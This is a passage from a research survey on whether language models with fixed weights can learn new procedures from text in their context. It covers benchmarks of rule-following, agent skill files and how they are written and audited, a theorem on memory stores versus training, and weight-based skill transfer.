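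Dou and colleagues sorted the failed answers by type of error, and an answer could have more than one. GPT-5.1 ignored something in the document in 55% of its failed answers, misused something in it in 62%, and broke a formatting instruction in 35%. The models that solved more tasks tended to ignore less, but all ten models misused what they read in at least 60% of their failures.

### Quoting a rule and applying it

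An invented harbour shows how a model can read a rule, repeat it accurately and still get the answer wrong. The harbour's standard docking fee is 40 coins, and its long rule book includes these two rules:

- *Rule 3.* A ship that docks after sunset pays double the standard fee.
- *Rule 7.* The harbour office treats a ship carrying medicine as having docked at noon.

Suppose a model is asked what a ship carrying medicine pays if it docks at midnight. The right answer is 40 coins, because rule 7 changes the docking time that rule 3 depends on. A model that finds rule 3 may quote it and answer 80. It could even quote both rules and still answer 80, if it misread rule 7 as being about record-keeping.

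Most questions about the harbour would not reveal that a model had ignored rule 7. It would still give the right fee for salt at noon, salt at midnight and medicine at noon. Searching the rule book may not help, because a search for the fee of a ship that docks at midnight should return rule 3 but could miss rule 7, which mentions neither fees nor night.

One CL-bench task produced a similar failure. The model was given a manual for controlling delivery drones, and the user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusting wind, using a command to override the safety checks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro found no such command in the manual and rightly refused to use it. It then had to write a safe alternative. Its plan left out the request for airspace clearance that the manual required before a flight, although its explanation mentioned a related error code. The plan also didn't specify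 which drone to send or where to send it. The response passed two of the four checklist items.

### Why the models fail

Models might fail these tests because they overlook parts of a long text, because they reason badly about what they have read, or because they can't acquire certain abilities unless their weights change.

There is good evidence that models overlook details in the instructions. Every model whose results Dou and colleagues broke down by input length did worse as the input grew, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost more than 20 percentage points from the shortest inputs to the longest. Zhong and colleagues looked at the 281 tasks that GPT-5.1 failed by a single checklist item. In three quarters of them, the missed item was a local requirement about what a valid answer must contain or how to produce it. For example, a manual for monitoring a computer system might require an exact warning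 phrase whenever an event number is missing, and a model that noticed the missing number but worded the warning differently would fail.

These failures do not seem to come from length alone, because giving the model a shorter selection of text helped little, if at all. Zhong and colleagues tried twelve methods of searching, reorganising or checking, and none beat reading the whole document by more than one percentage point. They estimate that the user's question gives no hint of 77% of these local requirements, so a search based on the question is unlikely to find them.

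Telling the model to look for requirements worked better. When Zhong and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to list everything a valid answer would need, its lists covered 94% of the local requirements on the experts' checklists, which it had not seen. They then had it write an answer with the list in view, check the answer against the list and correct it. This raised its score from 22.6% to 28.1%, which they report as the best result on CL-bench so far, and raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 16.1% to 22.3%. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain, because a general critique that used as much didn't help, and a list that didn't match the task made answers worse.

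But the list removed only about a fifth of the errors on individual items. The model could usually state a requirement and still break it, so overlooking requirements can't explain all the errors. Reasoning must matter too. Dou and colleagues compared two groups of legal tasks. Models did much better when they had to find and apply a stated provision than when they had to weigh evidence and advise a client, by more than 25 percentage points for one model. Both groups of tasks were based on unfamiliar documents, so novelty can't account for the difference. Setting GPT-5.1 to reason harder raised its score only modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%.

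GPT-5 succeeded on small invented grammars, which rules out a strict limit that would prevent a model from learning even simple new rules without changes to its weights. It did worse on large grammars, perhaps because a frozen model can use only a limited amount of new material at once. It may also have overlooked material it had been given, since most of its errors on the large grammars involved words that were in the list provided.

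To separate these, researchers would need to give one model the same material in its context and through training, and see whether training starts to work better as the amount of material grows. Aycock and colleagues made part of this comparison with the Kalamang example sentences, but with only one amount of material, and the results were mixed. Gemini did 6 to 12 points worse after training on the sentences than when it read them in its context. A small Llama model translated into Kalamang better after training, scoring 18.5 against 7.3 for a related model that read the sentences in its context. NLLB, a small model built for translation, scored 34.2 after about an hour of training, nearly matching Gemini with the whole book in its context. Which method works better may depend on how good the model already is at using its context.

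### From a rule book to a new field

Byrnes's claim was about mastering an entire science from a textbook, and none of these tests comes close to that. A CL-bench document is usually about a twentieth as long as a 200,000-token textbook. Dou and colleagues also say that only the knowledge in their tasks is new, and that the model must already be able to reason with it. The harbour rules are also new, but applying them takes only the familiar skills of doubling a number and following an "as if".

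The tests show that models can apply rules that are new to them, often enough to refute the idea that text in the context supplies only facts to repeat. But models do this unreliably, and they do worse when there are more rules or when they have to infer the rules from data. A new science would involve both conditions, so the results give Byrnes's doubt some support, though the models tested were from 2025 and earlier. The results give much less support to the idea that a frozen model can't learn an unfamiliar procedure of a few pages, particularly if the pages include worked examples and the model checks its work against a list of the requirements.

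## Do stored procedures make agents better at their work?

Developers now write procedures of a few pages into skill files for agents to open. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million of these files in public collections, though some may be copies. In half of the files the researchers could download, the main instructions were under about 1,200 tokens, far shorter than the average CL-bench document. A skill file can improve an agent's work only if the agent finds it, applies it correctly and gains something it didn't already have.

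### How an agent uses a skill file

A skill is a small folder that must contain a text file called SKILL.md, which gives a name and a short description, followed by instructions. The folder may also hold scripts, templates, reference tables and worked examples. A program called a *harness*, such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Google's Gemini CLI, connects the model to these folders and to tools such as the terminal.

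Suppose a biologist asks an agent to fill in a workbook of protein measurements using Excel formulas, and one of the agent's folders is about spreadsheets. The agent uses the folder in stages:

1. Before work starts, the harness copies the name and description of every available skill into the context, and nothing else from the folders.
2. The model compares the descriptions with the task and decides which skills look useful.
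3. It opens SKILL.md in the spreadsheet folder, which brings the full instructions into its context.
4. It follows the instructions, adapts them to this workbook, and opens reference tables or runs scripts where the instructions call for them.

This is a form of retrieval in which the model chooses what to read. The stages save space, since an agent can have a hundred skills available and read only two. Unlike a written recipe, a script also lets the computer carry out the steps, so the model only has to start it correctly.

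Agents can solve about as many tasks even when a much smaller share of the files they open is correct. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) put each task's correct files into collections of different sizes. Of the files that agents opened, 29.6% were correct in collections of 5 files and only 3.3% in collections of 100. But agents solved 36.4% of tasks with 5 files and 39.3% with 100. Even in the largest collections, they opened more than half of the correct files, along with many others, some of which may have helped.

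### Files from people and files from the model

SkillsBench measures how much skill files help agents. Its 87 tasks come from eight fields, including finance, natural science and software engineering. Li and colleagues estimate that 81 of the tasks would take a specialist at least an hour. A program called the *grader* checks each result. People wrote the skill files from their knowledge of the field, and the rules required each file to cover a class of problems. An automated check rejected submissions whose files contained expected outputs or commands copied from the reference solution.

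Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness on every task, three times with the files and three times without. On average, the files raised the pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, improved least, from 16.0% to 20.1%, as one would expect if models need some skill to use instructions. The pattern was less regular among stronger models. GLM 5.1 gained most, from 32.7% to 58.4%, while GPT-5.5 in the same harness started higher and gained less, from 51.5% to 67.3%.

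The files added 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues think this is because training data contains much more programming and mathematics. Gemini likewise gained more from a grammar of Kalamang than from a grammar of a language that was probably in its training data.

Files of short or medium length raised the pass rate by about 20 points, while the most comprehensive ones raised it by 0.7 points. Length may not be the cause, since each task has its own files and the long ones may have been written for harder tasks. Li and colleagues also didn't test agents given irrelevant text of the same length, so they can't rule out that some of the gain came from having more text.

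With three of the agents, they also tried files that the agent wrote itself before attempting the task:

| Agent | Pass rate without a file | Change with people's files | Change with the agent's own files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

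Li and colleagues give three reasons for the drop. In some runs the agent never found the file it had written. Writing the file also took effort away from the task, and some files contained errors stated with confidence. Only the last reason concerns the files' contents, so the drop makes the advice look worse than it was. Still, an agent that writes instructions before trying a task can include only what it already knows or can work out, so there was little reason to expect a gain.

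### Files that agents write after trying

Jiang and colleagues studied skill files written from an agent's past attempts. They chose tasks that the agent solved only some of the time and collected transcripts of its attempts. For each task, they gave a model five transcripts and asked it to write one skill file with steps, common failures and a way to check the result. The model had to leave out file paths and data specific to the task. The agent then retried the task with the file available.

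One set of tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2, a test of work at the command line. On these tasks GPT-5.3-Codex, working in Codex, succeeded 59.4% of the time with no help. Jiang and colleagues varied how many of the five earlier attempts had succeeded, and compared skill files with a cleaned-up record of the same attempts:

| Earlier attempts | Success with a skill file | Success with the record |
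|---|---|---|
| 5 successes | 75.5% | 44.5% |
| 4 successes, 1 failure | 72.9% | 40.0% |
| 3 successes, 2 failures | 78.1% | 41.9% |
| 2 successes, 3 failures | 68.4% | 36.8% |
| 1 success, 4 failures | 71.0% | 27.1% |
| 5 failures | 51.6% | 28.4% |

Jiang and colleagues repeated this with two agents on three sets of tasks. In all six combinations, the agents scored higher with files based on five successes than they did unaided, and lower with files based on five failures. This gives some support to Patel's saxophone example, in which a teacher writes notes each time a pupil fails. But real practice normally includes some successes, and a file based on one success and four failures also beat the unaided score in all six combinations. In one combination the margin was less than a point, and that agent did worse than unaided with some files based on more successes, so small differences mean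 little.

The model that wrote the files also had to be told which attempts had worked. When Jiang and colleagues withheld this information from the model as it wrote Terminal-Bench 2 files based on three successes and two failures, the score fell from 78.1% to 58.7% for the Codex agent and from 74.6% to 40.0% for an agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro. The transcripts were the same, so the model evidently couldn't reliably identify from them which attempts to imitate. Greenblatt named weakness at this kind of self-checking as one of the ways models learn less well than people.

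These scores come from the same tasks that produced the files. Even without specific paths or data, a file based on a successful attempt can contain the order of steps that solves that task. Jiang and colleagues also chose tasks that the agent could already solve some of the time, so the experiment shows only that the files made it more reliable at such tasks.

### Why the files help

One example is an online shop whose checkout page was too slow. The page needed three pieces of information from slow outside services: the user's identity, the shop's settings and the user's profile. It could not fetch the profile until it had identified the user. The grader required the checkout to take less than 800 milliseconds and to contact the real services.

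An agent with the record of earlier attempts requested the user and the settings together, waited for both, and then requested the profile. The checkout took 915 milliseconds. An agent with the skill file requested the profile as soon as the user arrived, without waiting for the settings, and the checkout took about 712 milliseconds. The file contained the general advice to start each request as soon as the information it depends on is ready. A model trained on a lot of code has probably encountered this advice before, so the file may have helped only by supplying it at the right moment.

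Jiang and colleagues call this effect *procedural anchoring* and think it is the main way skill files help. They compared 528 sets of three runs on the same task: one without help, one with the record and one with a skill file. A language model judge labelled how each skill file had affected its run. It labelled 65.7% of cases "procedural anchor", meaning that the file supplied a usable procedure, order of steps or plan for checking, and 4.5% "knowledge injection", meaning that the file supplied knowledge the agent lacked. The other labels were for warnings about pitfalls, files with no real effect and files that did harm.

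There are several reasons not to read these percentages as shares of the benefit:

- The judge knew whether each run had succeeded, and saw at most the first 4,000 and last 8,000 characters of each transcript.
- It gave each file one label, though a file can supply both a procedure and a missing fact.
- A person checked a separate classification of successes and failures, and the reported checks don't cover these labels.
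- In that other classification, the judge described 10.4% of the unaided runs as successes guided by a skill file, although Jiang and colleagues had not supplied one.

The judge also credited the files with nearly every success in the runs that had them. But those runs succeeded 61.9% of the time, compared with 59.1% for the unaided runs, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference, −2.3 to +8.0 points, includes zero. Many of the successes labelled "procedural anchor" would probably have happened without a file. The labels describe how agents appeared to use the files, but don't establish whether the agents would have failed without them.

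Other results make the explanation more plausible. The judge attributed failure to software setup problems in 5.3% of unaided runs, but in only 0.2% of runs with a skill file. Output format errors fell from 7.4% to 3.2%. Wrong algorithms fell only from 8.3% to 7.4%, so the files seem to have helped more with carrying out the work than with thinking of a solution.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether any short plan would work as well as skill files. On 26 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, the Gemini agent succeeded 50.0% of the time without help and 47.7% with a short plan that looked like a procedure but was based only on the task's instructions and had never been tried out. Its success rate was 59.2% with a template that instructed it to work out its tests first, and 79.2% with skill files.

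### Procedures from other problems

*Reasoning Memory*, a system from the University of California, Los Angeles, and Meta, uses procedures from different problems. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (Wu, Sachan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team built it from a public collection of worked solutions in mathematics, science and programming. A model split each solution into about ten smaller questions and wrote a short general procedure for each, leaving out the calculations. This produced 32 million question-procedure pairs, with procedures averaging about 208 tokens.

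Suppose a problem asks for the last two digits of 7 to the power 2026. The system works roughly like this:

1. Software starts the model's reasoning with a sentence about searching for a similar, more basic problem. The model completes it with a query, such as "how to find the last digits of a large power".
2. Software searches the stored questions for close matches and retrieves their procedures. One might advise working out small powers until the endings repeat, then using the length of the cycle.
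3. The model makes several attempts with each procedure. Here the endings are 07, 49, 43 and 01, and then they repeat. Since 2026 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, the answer is 49.
4. Software keeps the shortest attempts, because models tend to write more when they are unsure.

Wu and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on six sets of problems. With 30 attempts at each problem, the system improved accuracy by an average of 19.5% over the same models without retrieval. The improvement was 8.9% over models that had no procedures but made as many attempts and chose among them in the same way, so about half of the total gain came from making more attempts and choosing among them.

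The remaining gain is modest but good evidence that a model can apply a written procedure to a problem other than the one it came from. Retrieving ordinary documents for reasoning models often helped little and sometimes lowered their scores. The form of the text may explain some of the difference, because a procedure already states the method that a model would have to extract from a textbook page.

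All of these models could already do the individual steps. In the example, a model that hasn't learned that last digits repeat in cycles can still multiply and find a remainder. The stored procedure provides a way to use those abilities, much as a tactical maxim might help a chess player who is good enough to see when it applies.

### Practice on one version, a test on another

A fairer test of stored procedures gives the agent one version of a task to practise on and another to solve. In *SkillEvolver*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prepared 83 of the SkillsBench tasks this way. Agents made four attempts at the practice version, each with a different plan. Another agent compared the better attempts with the worse ones, wrote a skill file, and revised it after four more attempts. A separate agent checked that the file didn't just copy numbers or answers from the practice version.

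Claude Opus 4.6 solved 29.9% of the held-out versions without a file, 43.6% with files written by people and 56.8% with the files that came from practice. The agent's weights didn't change, so anything it carried from the practice version to the test had to be in the file.

Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, used the same data with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna. Their method gives one agent the job of improving the files:

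1. An agent attempts the practice version with the current file.
2. The improving agent reads the transcript, the grader's code and the reference solution, and works out what went wrong.
3. It writes one or two revised files, and software scores a fresh agent's attempts with each.
4. A separate reviewer rejects files that contain no real change or that the agent never opened.
5. The improving agent chooses which file to keep, then stops or tries again. It can write at most four revised files for each task.

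The improving agent gets its own instructions from a skill file, so Tao and colleagues let it practise improving that file too. The agent rewrote its rule for choosing between files with equal scores, so that it would choose a new file only if the transcript showed progress on the problem the file was meant to fix. With this and other changes, the average pass rate on the 83 tasks rose from 55.9% to 60.7%.

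| Help for GPT-6 Luna | All 83 tasks | Mathematics (5) | Cybersecurity (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 36.0% | 51.4% |
| Files the agent wrote without trying | 42.9% | 36.0% | 45.7% |
| Files from people | 56.4% | 40.0% | 68.6% |
| Skill∞ files | 60.7% | 92.0% | 51.4% |

Files that a model wrote without trying the tasks again did not improve its score, while files revised after trials raised the score by 15 points. *FreeEvolve* (2026) reports a similar contrast for files about how to improve other files. In every environment, the files that drew on the results of completed runs did better than the files a model had rewritten without seeing any results.

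Tao and colleagues had the agent practise on the training versions, but they also scored revised files on validation tasks and don't state whether these were separate from the final test. If the two overlapped, the method could have favoured files that happened to suit the test. Even if they were separate, the agent had practised on a closely related version of each test task, so the results don't show that a file from one kind of work helps with another.

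In cybersecurity, the Skill∞ files added nothing to the unaided score, while files written by people added 17.2 points. With seven tasks and five attempts at each, this is a difference of six attempts out of 35. The difference also depended on the setup. When Tao and colleagues ran GPT-6 Luna in another harness, it scored 68.6% with the Skill∞ files and 65.7% with the files written by people. An older model scored 62.9% with the Skill∞ files and 74.3% with the files written by people. These samples are too small to show that practice can't produce good files in cybersecurity.

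Practice and expertise did seem to supply different things. On tasks that the agent never solved unaided or with people's files, it succeeded 30.5% of the time with Skill∞ files, so trial and error could find some things that the experts had left out. But trial and error also often missed things that the experts knew. On tasks that the agent never solved unaided but solved at least 40% of the time with people's files, it succeeded 29.2% of the time with Skill∞ files.

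Both methods depend on automatic scoring. Jiang's results show how much worse the files can become when their author doesn't know which attempts succeeded. Tao and colleagues accept that their method is limited to work that a program can score reliably. An automatic grader can check whether a program runs fast enough, but it can't easily score how interesting a podcast clip is or how sensible a diagnosis is when nobody knows the right answer.

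### Procedure or missing information?

In one of the Skill∞ tasks, an agent had to export the parts of a 3D model as separate files. It exported all 60 individual pieces of the practice model correctly, but at least one of the files that combined several pieces was wrong. The improving agent looked at the program that had produced the expected answers. The program assigned each piece to the nearest named group above it and placed every piece by its position in the whole scene. The improving agent wrote both rules into the skill file and added a script that followed them. The agent doing the task had failed all five test attempts with the starting skill file, and it passed all five with the new one.

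The new file contained a procedure and a script, but the improving agent had also learned which conventions the expected answers followed. An agent that knew those conventions might have written the script itself. The gain looks procedural, but much of it may have come from supplying a missing fact about the conventions.

Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, looked for cases like this in SkillsBench itself. They compared the task instructions, graders and people's skill files, and found three tasks in which the file disclosed a requirement that the instructions left out:

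- *Earthquake distances.* The grader accepted only distances within 0.01 kilometres of its own answer. The skill file named the map projection that produced that answer, but the instructions didn't mention a projection. Three ways of measuring the distance to one earthquake gave 3,553, 3,878 and 4,153 kilometres, and only the 3,878 from the named projection passed.
- *Protein measurements.* The instructions asked for Excel formulas, but the grader read only the stored results of those formulas. Some programs save a formula without working out its result, so the grader finds an empty cell. The skill file told the agent to recalculate before saving.
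- *Floods.* The instructions didn't define a flood. The skill file specified which official flood level to use and how to compare the day's measurements with it.

Zhang and Long confirmed the problem in the first two cases by running the grader. Of two workbooks with the same 143 formulas, the one without stored results passed three of six checks, and the one with them passed all six. They established the problem in the flood case by reading the code.

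Agents scored an average of 5.0% on these three tasks without the files and 79.6% with them. Zhang and Long calculate that the files raised scores by an average of 18.7 points across the whole benchmark, or 16.1 points excluding these three tasks. Their 18.7-point figure is higher than the 16.6 points Li and colleagues report because the two analyses used different sets of runs.

The three tasks therefore account for only a small part of the benefit, and the files for those tasks contained other guidance too. But Zhang and Long don't claim to have found every such case. They left some tasks for later, including two with some of the largest gains, one of which went from 0% to 97.4%. To measure how much of a gain comes from disclosure, researchers would have to add the missing requirement to the task instructions and then compare scores with and without the file. Zhang and Long wrote such instructions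 for the three tasks but haven't run agents on them.

The audit also shows why the labels in Jiang's study can't settle the question. A judge could reasonably label "Recalculate before saving" an anchor, because it is a step in a procedure. But an agent that knows how to recalculate a workbook may lack only the fact that someone will read the stored results. Facts like this are often written as instructions.

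People who design skill files partly aim for this. The agent that writes files in SkillEvolver leaves out anything a model would probably know from its training, and Li and colleagues advise authors to focus on details that matter to the grader and that an agent can't infer. These choices make a file more useful and fill it with information. The gains are still real. Much of what new employees learn is local conventions, such as which projection a laboratory uses or which program will read a spreadsheet, and a store is well suited to holding these.

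Zhang and Long also examined whether skill files make agents worse at some tasks. Li and colleagues had reported lower scores on 13 of the 87 tasks. In the runs Zhang and Long analysed, there were statistically significant gains on 26 tasks and no significant losses. With three attempts or fewer in each condition, chance alone can produce many apparent losses and can also hide small real ones.

### Which practice can be written down

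People learn from practice which steps tend to fail, for example, and with repetition they no longer need to recall their instructions. A skill file can store what an agent learns, but it can't give a frozen model the compiled rules that Anderson described, so the agent has to reread the file in each session and work out how it applies. A model reads a page in seconds, but it can make a new mistake each time it interprets it. Jiang's judge found that agents ignored or misapplied the skill file in 10.0% of runs.

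SkillEvolver gives the clearest evidence that text can store the results of practice, because its files improved performance on versions of the tasks that the agent had not practised on. Part of the gain may come from conventions that better instructions would have included. But the agent had to discover them through trial and feedback, and a later agent could benefit without repeating the trials. A frozen agent can therefore gain something lasting from practice, at least if it can save files.

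Recording what an agent learns from practice works best when a program can check whether each attempt succeeded, when the lesson is a step, a convention or a working script, and when the next task resembles the last. A lot of programming, data analysis and routine office work meets these conditions. Recording lessons works less well when the hard part is finding a new approach, and the files in Jiang's study helped least with such tasks.

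Patel's podcast editing has no reliable grader, and its lessons are hard to state. An agent could save the clips that did well, along with its guesses about why. But audience figures arrive late and depend on the guest, the title and the week's news as well as on the choice of clip. After fifty episodes, the agent might have saved many guesses without knowing which were right.

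## What does changing the weights add that a store cannot?

An agent that saves its lessons in files has to read and interpret them again in every session. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) argue in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* that such an agent isn't really learning. They compare it to someone who writes a lesson in a diary and benefits only if the situation reminds her to look it up and she does, whereas someone who has absorbed the lesson has it with her everywhere.

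Xu and colleagues also draw on research into expertise. In 1981 Michelene Chi and colleagues found that beginners in physics sorted problems by surface features, such as whether they involved a sloping plane, while experts sorted them by principles such as the conservation of energy. Xu and colleagues conclude that people become experts by reorganising what they know, and that an agent with fixed weights can't do this however many notes it keeps. They support the argument with a theorem.

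### A theorem about new combinations

The theorem is about tasks that require a system to combine familiar things in pairs. Suppose a laboratory has 100 chemicals and its own rule for which of them may share a shelf. With *k* chemicals there are *N* = *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, or 4,950 here. An agent has a store of past decisions, each about one pair, and must answer questions about pairs chosen at random.

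1. If the store contains the pair, the agent looks up the decision and gets it right.
2. If it doesn't, the agent retrieves some other decisions and tries to work out the answer. Let *a* be the largest share of unseen pairs that the frozen model can get right in this way.
3. With *n* pairs in the store, the agent's accuracy over all pairs is therefore at most (*n* + *a*(*N* − *n*)) / *N*.
4. To reach a target accuracy *t*, it needs at least *N*(*t* − *a*) / (1 − *a*) stored pairs.

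For a target of 90%, the laboratory's agent needs:

| Share of unseen pairs the model gets right (*a*) | Stored pairs needed, out of 4,950 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3,960 |
| 0.8 | 2,475 |
| 0.85 | 1,650 |
| 0.9 or more | No minimum |

In the first row, the agent gets all 3,960 stored pairs right and half of the other 990, which makes 4,455, or 90% of the total. If the laboratory had ten times as many chemicals (1,000), the same agent would need about a hundred times as many stored pairs (399,600).

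A system that learns the rule itself doesn't have to cover the pairs one by one. Xu and colleagues use a standard result from learning theory, which says that a suitable learner needs a number of examples on the order of

(*d* log(1/δ) + log(1/β)) / δ

Here δ is the error rate we accept, β is the chance we accept of drawing an unhelpful set of examples, and *d* measures how rich the family of possible rules is. The number of pairs doesn't appear in the formula. For some families of rules, *d* grows with the number of chemicals, but even then it can grow much more slowly than the number of pairs.

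Their example is a rule that combines any two numbers from 1 to 100 by multiplying them, adding a secret number and keeping the remainder after division by 101. Someone tells the learner that 7 and 20 give 52. Since 7 × 20 is 140, which leaves a remainder of 39, the secret number must be 13. From this one answer, the learner can work out the answer for every other pair, instead of needing thousands of stored answers. For 9 and 30, the product is 270, the remainder is 68, and the answer is 81.

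### The assumption behind the proof

A frozen model that read the same example could do the same calculation. If it did so reliably, *a* would be close to 1 and the model would also need only one stored example. Xu and colleagues say that frozen models are bad at this kind of arithmetic when the numbers are large, but an agent that can run a short program doesn't have to do the arithmetic unaided. The theorem gives the number of examples a store needs if the model is poor at new combinations, but it can't establish whether the model is poor at them.

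The store in the theorem also contains only solved cases. A real laboratory would probably write down the rule, and an agent that read "keep oxidisers away from solvents" could apply it to pairs nobody had asked about. Xu and colleagues accept that a system can be given the rule, or work it out from what it reads, without training. They still claim that experience never makes a frozen agent better at unseen pairs, because each session adds to *n* and leaves *a* unchanged. This is true of an agent that saves only cases, but the agents in SkillEvolver saved general procedures, which helped them with versions of the tasks they hadn't practised.

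Xu and colleagues originally claimed to prove that *a* must stay well below 1 whenever the retrieved examples contain too little information to identify the rule. They corrected this in a later version of the paper. A model with too little information will sometimes settle on the wrong rule, but it may still be right about almost every pair, because the wrong rule may differ from the right one on only a few. In the corrected appendix, they write that researchers have to measure *a* unless they know that the possible rules disagree about many pairs, and that the theorem sets no minimum for the store once reading alone reaches the target. Yet in the abstract of the same version, they still describe a ceiling that "no increase in context size or retrieval quality can overcome".

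They don't report measuring *a* for a leading model, or comparing training with reading using the same amount of computing power for both. The other half of the theorem also needs testing, because it assumes that the right rule is in the family the learner considers and that training finds it, whereas a real model may memorise its examples. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary fine-tuning mostly changes how a model gets at knowledge it already has, so they want more targeted ways of changing weights.

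### Lessons in weights and lessons in a store

Xu and colleagues rely on other people's experiments for evidence that training does better in practice. One comes from *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, a 2024 paper by Oded Ovadia and colleagues that compared the two methods. In Xu and colleagues' summary, retrieval was excellent for recalling facts about rarely mentioned subjects, but only fine-tuning could improve reasoning beyond what the model could already do. This fits the usual advice to look up facts and train skills. But how much a model can do with retrieved text depends on the model, so a comparison from 2024 is a poor guide to the limits of retrieval in 2026.

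The experiment they call most direct is by Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ParamMem*. It tested agents that could attempt a problem up to five times and wrote a short reflection after each failure. Agents of this kind tend to repeat the same wrong diagnosis, so the researchers compared two ways of giving them other ideas:

- *A store.* Software retrieved records of similar problems that the agent had already solved, and added them to its context.
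- *A trained module.* The researchers fine-tuned a separate small model on problems paired with notes about them. For programming and mathematics, the notes listed likely mistakes. The module then wrote a fresh note for each new problem, and software added it to the agent's context.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the agent, the scores were:

| Test | Agent alone | With the store | With the trained module |
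|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 59.2% | 79.6% | 82.9% |
| MBPP (programming) | 47.6% | 64.8% | 67.0% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 48.2% | 73.0% | 68.0% |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 57.7% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (combining facts) | 40.3% | 80.3% | 88.7% |

The main results don't fully support Xu and colleagues' claim that changing the weights works better than using the store here, and that the margin grows on types of question held out of training. The store did better on MATH, where seeing how someone solved a similar problem is especially useful, and Yao and colleagues' main experiments don't compare familiar types of question with held-out ones.

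The two methods also used different material. The store contained the agent's own solutions, while the module was trained on notes written by a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini. When the Llama model wrote the training notes itself, the module lost its advantage on HumanEval, scoring 78.1% against the store's 79.6%, but it still led by about four points on HotpotQA. So part of the module's original advantage on programming came from who wrote the notes.

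The agent's own weights stayed fixed, and anything the module had learned reached the agent as text. The experiment therefore compares two sources of text for a frozen agent. Yao and colleagues think the module helps because its suggestions are more varied, which gives the agent more chances to find the real cause of its failure. Across five sets of problems, the variety of an agent's reflections had an average correlation of 0.76 with its success.

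Using both the store and the module worked best. On MATH the combination reached 75.5%, and when the Llama model wrote its own training notes, the combination scored 86.6% on HumanEval and 83.3% on HotpotQA. Agents with both also got to retry problems they had failed with the module alone, so the extra attempts may explain some of the improvement. A module trained from a 30-billion-parameter model also helped an agent with 80 billion parameters. On a harder programming test, that agent solved 52.0% of problems alone, 62.0% with the store, 64.7% with the module, and 68.0% with both.

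### Adding facts, then adding the ability to use them

The agent in ParamMem could still read, but *Knowledge is Not Enough* (Tang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) studied what a model can do when the new material is only in its weights. It used SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. A model normally sees the passage with the question, but here it had to learn the passage through fine-tuning and then answer without it.

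Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any training on the passages. Training it on the passages themselves raised this only to 33.5%. Adding statements that a model had derived from the passages raised it to 39.7%. Predicting the words of a text is evidently a poor way to learn to answer questions about it. Ryle described a similar problem in a man who could recite a table of distances but not reason with it.

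Tang and colleagues thought that the model lacked a general skill of using what it had just learned, and that they could train this skill once and reuse it:

1. They fine-tuned the model on one set of documents.
2. They trained the result by reward to answer questions about those documents from memory.
3. For each weight, they subtracted its value after step 1 from its value after step 2. They called the full list of differences a *skill vector*.
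4. They took the original model, fine-tuned it on new documents, and added the skill vector to its weights.

Suppose one weight is 0.53 after the first step and 0.51 after the second, so the skill vector's value for that weight is −0.02. If the same weight is 0.56 in the model that has learned the new documents, adding the skill vector changes it to 0.54. Doing this addition for every weight takes very little computing, and the model needs no reward training on the new documents.

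| Test, with the documents withheld | Fine-tuning alone | With the skill vector |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, one passage at a time | 39.7% | 56.9% |
| SQuAD, 200 passages learned together | 50.6% | 58.7% |
| SQuAD, 2,067 passages learned together | 43.4% | 49.2% |
| LooGLE (questions about long documents) | 30.1% | 38.1% |
| ToolBench (using online services) | 21.9% | 32.2% |

The ToolBench result is the most interesting for skills. The model saw only the names of the services and had to rely on its training to call them. The skill vector came entirely from film services, yet it improved the success rate in all 20 other categories that Tang and colleagues tested. In one case, a user wanted to download an Instagram post from an account that turned out to be private. The fine-tuned model recalled the right tool but made up others when that tool returned an error, while the model with the skill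 vector handled the error.

Tang and colleagues also found that learning the documents and learning to use them changed the weights in unrelated directions, almost at right angles to each other. Two rounds of fine-tuning on documents changed the weights in clearly similar directions, so changes to billions of weights don't always look unrelated. The angle alone doesn't prove that the two changes do separate jobs, though the successful transfers make that more believable. Peng and colleagues likewise found facts and procedures partly separable in a small model's weights.

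The experiment is good evidence that training can add a reusable skill. It is weaker evidence that a store could not provide the same benefit, because the main comparisons don't include a model that reads the documents when it answers. Part of what the skill vector adds must be the ability to recall information from the weights, which a model needs less when the relevant document is in its context.

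### What training misses and reading catches

Suppose an invented person and town appear in a model's training data only in the sentence "Olive Penhale is the mayor of Tarnwick". The model learns by predicting each word from the words before it, so training makes it more likely to write "the mayor of Tarnwick" after "Olive Penhale is", but gives it no practice at producing her name after the town's. The model may therefore answer correctly when asked who Olive Penhale is, but it will probably fail when asked who the mayor of Tarnwick is.

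A model trained on "A is B" often can't get from B back to A, even when it can use the concepts involved, such as "mayor", correctly. Lukas Berglund and colleagues called this the *reversal curse*. If the sentence is in its context, however, the model can easily answer questions in either direction.

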